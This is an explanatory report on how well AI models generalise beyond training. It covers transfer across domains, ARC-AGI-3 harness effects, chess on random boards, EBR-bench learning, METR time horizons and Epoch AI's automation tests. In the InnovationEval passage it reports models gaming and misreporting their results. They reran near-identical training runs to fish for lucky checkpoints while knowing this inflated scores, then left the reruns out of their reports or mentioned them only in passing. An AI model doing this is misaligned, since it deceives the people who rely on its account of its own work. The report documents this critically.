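Before training, the model recognised 27 percent of 347 true theorems as true. After imitation training, it recognised none. Every statement it had trained on was false, and it had learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample to any statement, true or false. The same collapse happened in four separate training runs and in a Gemma model.

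Reinforcement learning also trained the model only on false statements, yet it raised recognition of true theorems to 66 percent. Only complete success was rewarded, so a wrong counterexample earned no more than declining to give one, and the model learned to decline when unsure. In another version, the researchers gave partial credit for near misses and penalised declining. That version found counterexamples just as well (in 49 percent of cases, against 46) but recognised only 33 percent of true theorems, a difference that tests of the trained skill alone would have missed.

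The training also improved the model's performance in ordinary mathematics. The model scored 83 percent on school word problems before training, 82 percent after imitation and 88 percent after reinforcement learning. On a harder test, its score rose from 13 to 65 percent, but Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained model did badly largely because it ignored the required answer format. The smaller gain on word problems is better evidence, though only of near transfer.

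### Checkable answers and open-ended conversation

To train chatbots, developers collect people's preferences between pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and use its scores as the reward. They train mathematical reasoners with a different reward, so comparing a mathematics-trained model with a chat-trained one changes both the subject and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, web questions in many subjects, or open-ended chat. They also varied the reward independently where they could, but chat prompts have no correct answer to check.

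The table shows scores in percent. The conversation score is how often another AI model preferred the tested model's response over a reference model's, adjusted for length.

| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Checked answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Web questions | Checked answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
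| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Training with checked answers produced conversation scores of 30 to 35 percent, about half of what chat training achieved. A model that another team trained on 46 times as many web questions scored only 30.3 percent. With the reward model, conversation scores rose as the prompts became more open-ended.

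A program that checks the final answer doesn't reward clarity or useful detail, so there is little reason to expect training with it to improve them. A reward model may give higher scores to sound reasoning as well as good prose, which would explain why chat training helped with mathematics. But the chat prompts covered many subjects, so that result is not clear evidence of far transfer. The conversation test is also scored by an AI judge whose preferences probably resemble the reward model's, and that similarity favours the chat-trained copy. When Yin and colleagues switched to a different judge, all the conversation scores dropped, but the chat-trained copy still won more than twice as often as the mathematics-trained one.

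The gains in mathematics and programming seem to come more from making existing ability usable than from new knowledge. They were about the same whatever the prompts, and a thousand chat prompts were enough to produce most of them. In a repeat with an 8-billion-parameter model, the untrained version scored 32.9 percent in programming, compared with the smaller model's 58.5, but all the trained versions scored between 85 and 90, so the larger model could presumably already program before training. Answer format does not explain all of the gains, however, because reasoning errors on the mathematics test fell from 26.6 percent of answers to about 20, while format errors had been rare from the start.

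### Agents in unfamiliar surroundings

Yin and colleagues tested single replies, but the safety reviewer's laboratory project would require a model to act over many steps. The evidence on such agents is less encouraging. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, in one simulated environment at a time: an online shop, a household with chores, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, or a science laboratory. Training in the household raised success there by 47 points but lowered success in the shop from 34.4 to 15.2 percent. The researchers tested 18 combinations of starting model, training environment and unfamiliar environment, and performance fell in 16. In the simulated laboratory, it fell from 18 percent to between 10 and 14, whichever other environment the model had trained in.

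Before some runs, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on records of work in the shop, household and laboratory, but not the box puzzle. This reduced the loss in the shop after later practice on the box puzzle. Success there fell from 38.3 to 34.0 percent, compared with a fall from 34.4 to 15.0 percent without the fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning didn't protect the omitted puzzle. After practice in the shop, success on the puzzle fell from 14.1 to 9.0 percent, whereas without the fine-tuning it stayed at about 12.5 percent.

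Adding irrelevant details to the training environment, such as the colour of a wall, usually reduced the losses in other domains. With these details, training on household tasks left shopping success at 23.8 percent instead of 15.2, still well below its level before training.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found gains where Liu and colleagues mostly found losses. It trained a 35-billion-weight model to predict how a computer's command line would respond to an agent's actions. The model's predictions improved by 14.2 points for the command line, 11.5 for software projects, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for a standard protocol that connects models to tools. Predicting an environment's responses is useful for planning, but the experiment did not measure whether the model would choose better actions. The results may also differ from Liu and colleagues' because the model was larger, or because all four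 environments involved computers.

### What might carry over

Cheng and colleagues explain transfer as a change in which strategies a model prefers. Suppose that a model can solve a problem by algebra or by trying every possibility, and that reinforcement learning on another problem has changed how often it uses each strategy there. In their simplified mathematical account, with a single training problem,

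new chance of a strategy ∝ old chance × (chance on the training problem after training ÷ chance before)^*c*

where *c* measures how similar the two problems are in the model's internal representation. The chances are then rescaled to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the model first uses each strategy half the time on both problems, and training raises its use of algebra to 90 percent on the training problem. If *c* is 0.5, the model will now use algebra on the new problem 75 percent of the time. That helps if algebra works there, but if only trying every possibility works, the model's chance of choosing the right strategy has fallen from 50 to 25 percent. Similarity therefore determines how strongly the training carries over, while whether it helps depends on which strategy works on the new problem.

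The account fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, who classified solutions to 240 questions and found that training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. On one set of competition problems, training made the model more reliable, raising its success rate on a single attempt from 16 to 33 percent, but lowered the share it solved within 1,024 attempts from 90 to 83 percent. Yet on an unfamiliar planning puzzle, where success had been rare, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent.

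Researchers also credit transfer to general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, reasoning at greater length and checking one's work. Liu and colleagues found that training in environments that required long plans did less harm to performance in other environments. For example, training on the abstract box puzzle preserved performance in the laboratory environment better than training in the more realistic household did. This is weak evidence, because they tested only four environments. They also found that letting the model reason step by step during training helped preserve its performance in other environments, though it did not always improve performance in the training environment. Very long reasoning does not seem essential, since Yin and colleagues got their gains with responses of at most 3,072 tokens (word fragments), or a few pages of text.

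*Reasoning Gym* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on games improved by 21.8 points in algebra, and attributes the gain to practice in satisfying several constraints at once. But the model remained poor at the games, so it is hard to see how it could have learned that skill from them. A simpler explanation would be that it learned to give answers in the expected form.

The evidence is mixed on whether self-checking transfers between domains. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge, before attempting a problem, whether they could solve it or should pass it to a stronger system. The skill carried over to the other domains they tested. Training with reinforcement learning left the models' ability to solve problems intact, but training them to imitate bare yes-or-no labels reduced their mathematical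 performance to about a third of its earlier level, on average. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examined a different skill, noticing a mistake, by training models to revise a conclusion when the support for it is withdrawn. The models improved in the domain they trained on, but transfer to others varied so much that the paper concludes they had not learned a general procedure.

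### Small models and expensive environments

Almost all of these experiments used open models with 3 to 35 billion weights, and many of the tests were close to the training domain. Commercial models are much larger, and the results on languages suggest that size helps when data is scarce. But commercial models have already had a lot of reinforcement learning, so further training may bring out less unused ability, as with Gemma's small gains in mathematics. The experiments also rarely compare domains as far apart as software repair and running a laboratory project for several weeks.

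Developers' spending on industry-specific training, which Burnham counted in favour of the "contingent" world, is indirect evidence about transfer in the largest models. Liu and colleagues note that interactive environments are expensive to build, and sometimes impossible to build when the real system is private. Buyers therefore presumably expect more from them than from cheap mathematics problems.

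Companies can have reason to buy training problems in a specific domain even when training in other domains transfers substantially. In the experiment with four kinds of problem, mathematics training raised science scores by 9 points and science training raised them by 27. A company selling to laboratories would still pay for the science problems, even though mathematics training alone produced a third of the gain.

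A more informative measure would be how much each new environment adds to a model already trained in hundreds of others. A developer could measure this with a practical version of the loom test, by leaving one industry out of training and then testing the model on it. The safety reviewer could ask for the same test with laboratory planning left out, although the pretraining text would still contain the manuals.

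## How do AI systems do on problems made to be unfamiliar?

Most of the training experiments tested models on subjects they had at least read about, so the results provide little evidence about how models do on problems that no developer prepared for. Researchers have tried to build such problems, either by changing a familiar task so that remembered answers no longer work or by inventing a new one.

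### Changing a familiar task

Arithmetic in base 9 is a simple example of a changed task. The digits run from 0 to 8, and a 1 in the second column from the right stands for nine instead of ten. The sum 45 + 38 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, because 5 and 8 make thirteen, which is one nine with four left over. Adding and carrying follow the same procedure in both bases, so a model that has learned it should do about equally well in either. A model that relies on having seen thousands of similar sums should do worse in base 9.

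In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on 11 tasks and on altered versions of them, including arithmetic in unusual bases. The models could do the altered tasks to some extent, but they did consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. The following year Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used letter puzzles, in which the solver sees "a b c" become "a b d" and must say what "i j k" becomes. When they put the alphabet in a new order, people still did well but GPT models' scores dropped sharply. Taylor Webb and colleagues objected that the altered puzzles also require counting positions in the alphabet exactly, which language models of the time did badly. They found that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles if it could write and run code.

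These models are long out of date, but the objection applies to newer tests too. A low score on an altered task may mean that a model can't reason beyond familiar material, or that the alteration made the task harder in some other way.

### Chess on random boards

Chess lets researchers vary how familiar a problem is without knowing what a model was trained on, because records of master games show which positions are common. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the intermediate set, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start and discarded any position that was in the database. For the unfamiliar set, it put both kings and up to ten other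 pieces per side on random squares. These boards resemble the scrambled ones that Chase and Simon asked players to remember, but the models had to choose a move.

The researchers used a strong chess program to judge how much each move damaged the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 (ten pawns) and gave illegal moves that maximum. All the models played worse as the positions became less familiar. On random boards, models using little or no reasoning did no better than a program that picked legal moves at random. Successive versions of GPT played better, but their gains slowed, most of all on random boards. Reasoning for longer helped GPT-5, though each extra word of reasoning brought a smaller relative gain on unfamiliar boards.

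Models also made illegal moves much more often on random boards. Pleiss and colleagues consider this their best evidence that the models fail to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. But legal moves are probably also harder to find on random boards. When pieces are scattered around an exposed king, the player to move is more often in check, which makes most moves illegal.

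The random program also had a scoring advantage because it never made an illegal move. A model that played perfectly 60 percent of the time and illegally the other 40 percent would lose an average of 400 points a move, the same as a player who always moved legally but gave away four pawns' worth every time.

The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, run at its lowest reasoning setting. Current models usually reason at length on hard problems, so the comparison with random play tests them at their weakest. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* benchmark is a cleaner way to track newer models, since a program generated its 100 positions and they appear nowhere else. But new positions can still be of a familiar kind, so a good score on those puzzles would not show how well a model plays on random boards.

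### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that benchmarks mostly measured skill at particular tasks. Developers can raise skill at almost any single task by adding training examples or built-in knowledge, as they did for Go.

Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two people play chess equally well, but one has practised for 100 hours and the other for 10,000, the first learned far more efficiently. Under Chollet's definition, a system gets more credit for succeeding at tasks unlike those it has seen before, and less credit the more built-in knowledge and practice it needed.

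Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas, such as symmetry and the persistence of objects. Since every puzzle has its own rule, remembering old answers does not help.

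The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and a yearly competition. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in March 2025. The best competition entry scored about 20 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and 53.5 percent in 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25 percent.

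### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. The grid changes only after the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as door keys and flowers.

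Each game has at least six levels. The first shows the player how the game works and is so easy that random play sometimes completes it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

A model's score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with people who are new to the game. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. A model that tries everything will score badly even if it eventually wins, because it uses more actions than one that works out the rules early.

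ARC Prize gives the human score as 100 percent, meaning that people can solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from official records of play that the average human tester scored only 48 percent.

The table shows how AI scores rose during 2026. The standard harness is the software that ARC Prize uses to run every model the same way. A provider adapter is a harness that uses features the model's developer supplies.

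| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | 0.26% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

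ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It also highlights that Astra wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a compact shorthand to track the position and plan its moves. For instance, a player might note that a block slides until it hits a wall and that a gate opens when two blocks match. With those two rules, the player can test a dozen moves mentally, without using any actions, and then make only the ones that work.

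### Does the harness count as part of the ability?

In July the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, so it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn. The other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

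ARC Prize had already analysed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize attributed their low scores to three recurring reasoning errors. OpenAI's result suggests that some of what looked like poor reasoning, at least in GPT models, may have been forgetting.

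In September, GPT-6 Astra was tested with both ARC Prize's standard harness and the adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long records. The table shows Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
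| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal in the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. Astra can't have had much private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the adapter's benefit presumably came from keeping a better record of the game. The best run with the adapter also cost less than the best run in the standard harness, $18,817 compared with $26,098.

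Constantin also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

Chollet has proposed a rule for which harnesses are fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he excludes those built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. Astra's score with the adapter seems to meet this standard.

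The adapter score is the better guide to what a system can do. The standard harness measures how well a model decides what to write down, which is useful to know but can hide the model's other abilities. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, but not because they reasoned badly. In December, Gemini 4 Argon scored more than 30 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness, although Gemini solved nearly everything with its adapter. A safety reviewer who relied on the standard score would badly underestimate what a Gemini-based product could do.

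Models might also learn to improve their own harnesses. Researchers from Amazon and two German universities tested this in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, an October 2026 paper. EconoTimes describes the experiment in *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games*. Each model started with a minimal harness, revised it twice after trying it on five ARC-AGI-3 games, then used it on 20 other games. The researchers repeated this in 27 independent series.

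The revisions clearly helped on the five practice games. On the other 20, scores rose by an average of 2.8 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 7.4. The study found no reliable transfer to new games, though a modest benefit is possible. Harnesses designed by people have reached top scores on the public games, but their designers could study those games first.

### Learning from practice

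ARC-AGI-3 games take most people only a few minutes, so they cannot show whether a model keeps improving over many hours. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test this with *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based game. The benchmark uses a part of the game that takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through, with up to 21 objectives to complete. The models get the rulebook and can take notes between games.

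In Epoch AI's first results, published in July 2026 as *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, models' scores stayed roughly flat over 10 or 30 games. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but only because they started from a higher level.

Much of the trouble came from a mechanic called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play takes 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1, which allowed fewer than eight rounds, and did not learn to avoid fatigue. The models also tried few of the 32 basic deck types, although most of their games were only practice. A guide by an experienced player helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

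Epoch AI then changed its method to separate learning from initial skill. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* defines a model's learning score as

best of the last two games in a ten-game run − best score in a separate two-game run

In the two-game run, the model can take into account that it must do well immediately. Learning scores were close to zero or negative at the time of an outside audit in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

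The comparison with people is rough. Thirteen people completed the human study, and Epoch AI measured their learning by comparing their last two games with their first two. The participants knew the early games did not count, which may have lowered their early scores and exaggerated their learning. If so, the models' learning is even closer to that of humans than the title suggests.

A model can score highly without mastering the whole game. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without discovering its full potential. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it lets players avoid the fatigue and travel problems that the test is meant to include. The ban is reasonable for measuring broad mastery, but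 the model still made a real discovery about unfamiliar rules when it found the trick.

The auditors also thought that the test made learning unnecessarily hard. They noticed that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant stories. They suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models do this unprompted. The low scores in July therefore show that the models did not learn well on their own, but they don't show how much the models could have learned with better support.

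### How new is a new puzzle?

Keeping test questions secret does not make them unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could ask a model to invent and solve millions of ARC-like puzzles, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The secret puzzles would then closely resemble ones the model had practised on. The foundation believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether developers intended it or not.

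ARC puzzles store each colour as a number. In a test of Google's Gemini 3, the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, yet the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Gemini had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material, but knowing the colour code doesn't show that it had practised on millions of similar puzzles.

Small, specialised systems can also do well on ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry in 2025 used a model with 4 billion weights trained on artificial puzzles. In 2026 a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. A model that small is unlikely to be much use for law or biology, so a good score on new puzzles does not by itself show broad ability.

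ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because its games differ more from one another. But its score counts only the actions a model takes during a game, whereas Chollet's definition also counts the model's earlier practice. A person who has played a thousand puzzle games will probably learn the next one quickly, and the same may be true of a model. Outsiders don't know how many such games were in Astra's training. The rise from 0.26 to 99.9 percent in less than six months may be partly due to practice on similar games, as well as to better harnesses and better general learning.

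Astra's result would be less surprising if it had been trained on similar games, but it would still show a useful kind of transfer, because Astra had to discover the rules and goals of games it had never seen. The transfer would be nearer than it appears from the score, because the new games would belong to the same family of puzzle games as the training games.

Progress on other games makes it less likely that practice on ARC-like grids explains all of the models' improvement. Models began to learn *Earthborne Rangers* during the same months. They also improved quickly at *Slay the Spire*, a game of fighting monsters with a deck of cards. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models went within months from barely winning to winning more than 90 percent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 percent at the hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed a challenge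 in the sequel, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the sequel resembles the original, and developers may be training models on many kinds of games.

The foundation's report also argues that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on knowledge of the domain. The studies of doctors and chess masters cast doubt on that contrast, because people also reason much better about subjects they know. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same unfamiliar material and measure how fast each improves. EBR-bench is an attempt at such a comparison.

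These results should make the safety reviewer less confident that a model will fail in a laboratory just because it has never worked in one. A model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game might also learn from the early stages of the enzyme project. But the games respond to every move immediately and let the player restart after a mistake, so none of these tests measures how well a model learns from slow, expensive laboratory feedback.

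## Do scores on checkable tasks predict performance on open-ended work?

A program can check whether a game was won or whether repaired software passes its tests, but much professional work has no such check. No program can decide whether a research plan deserves a year of effort, so someone with experience has to judge it, and it may take months to find out whether they were right. The safety reviewer's enzyme project has a clear result at the end, but most of the decisions along the way require this kind of judgment. The time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, is based mainly on tasks that a program can score.

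### Fitting a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

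Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50 percent. The formula has the same form as the one behind Epoch AI's index, with task length as the measure of difficulty.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and *β* is 0.6, about the average METR found in 2025. The model should complete 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, is about 12 minutes.

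A model with a two-hour horizon has, on average, an even chance of completing software tasks that take people two hours, though the model usually works several times faster. Its chance of success can vary a good deal between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

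METR's human completion times are a weak point because the averages ignore failed attempts and some tasks have only an expert's guess. In a November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate, unless METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

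### Nine benchmarks in 2025

METR's own tasks were nearly all in software and research, so in July 2025 its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks in other domains.

| Domain | Horizon of the best models | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
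| Self-driving (Tesla) | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

These estimates are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no record of how long people took, so METR estimated the times. For one set of mathematics problems, a METR researcher timed himself. Where only a model's overall score was available, METR assumed *β* was 0.6.

The method also requires longer tasks to be harder, which isn't true in every domain. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but a person who can skip through a long video may find the answer in seconds.

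In visual computer use, a model operates ordinary programs and websites by clicking and typing. OSWorld, a benchmark for this skill, attributes 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks can't fully explain the poor results, because models also did badly on a benchmark that let them read the structure of each web page as text.

When two domains improve at the same rate, a fixed ratio between their horizons means that one trails the other by a fixed time. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling. METR also put computer use about two years behind. If METR's 2025 rates had continued, software horizons would have grown 32-fold in the next 20 months while self-driving horizons doubled, making the ratio between them 16 times as large.

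Models have since become much better at using computers. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75 percent of the tasks in an updated version of OSWorld, slightly more than the 72 percent that people completed in the original study. But most OSWorld tasks take a person only minutes, so a high score cannot show whether models could operate a computer through a job lasting several days.

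Model performance also differs among domains where answers are easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had a mathematics index of 170 and a software index of 164 on Epoch AI's scale. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general index but a higher software index, at 167. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis found the same weakness in a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on a test of 206 professional tasks in 11 domains, including law, biology and chip design, but did badly at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

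### METR's November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026 METR's tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It built longer tasks and some that are harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new checkable tasks, which is more than three working days for a skilled person. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the people METR tested.

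Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. In one task, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though accounts of this result differ.

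Both tasks are close to what METR's own staff do, so the judges know the work well, but the results are hard to interpret. Researchers presumably discard most of their own ideas for new evaluations, so a fair comparison would show how many human proposals the same judges would accept without knowing who wrote them. In the philosophy grading task, if the correct grade is whatever experts give, human graders have an advantage because they share the experts' training and tastes.

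In June, METR (2026) had noticed a similar contrast within a single model. It ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. That was only one task, but the weakness is plausible for a model trained mostly on problems where someone else had already chosen the measure of success.

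### Doing Epoch AI's work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, had earlier tried to hand over his tasks to AI, which failed on every one. In the larger test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks in five categories and graded the results with the checklists they would apply to an employee. Meeting every item would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

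The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the items on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still crammed its chart with information, while a staff designer drew a simple one.

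GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a small pilot on other models. It set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, whereas an experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first.

In November Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's general index.

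The test is biased towards failure because Epoch AI removed a simple charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing it makes sense for finding out what models still can't do. But a reader who sees only that every model failed every remaining task wouldn't know that Epoch AI now partly automates one of the original tasks.

### Rediscovering a research result

Epoch AI's other test, InnovationEval, measured whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each. Neither model had seen the paper describing the published method or could access the internet. The models had to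 think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the published method's improvement. But its version slowed training, and part of the gain came from something the task's rules didn't allow. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck, and their private reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report left them out.

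Newer models that had probably read the paper during training still did not match its results, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the published method without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

The comparison is demanding because journals and conferences publish the ideas that worked. A recent successful paper represents the best of many attempts by many teams, and most human researchers with the same budget would also fail to match it. The evaluation covers only one innovation so far. But the inflated results do not depend on how hard the target was, and they would worry anyone who has to rely on a model's account of its own laboratory work.

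### Passing medical examinations and helping patients

By 2023 language models could pass tests in the style of the American medical licensing examination. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps members of the public. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use.

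When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group.

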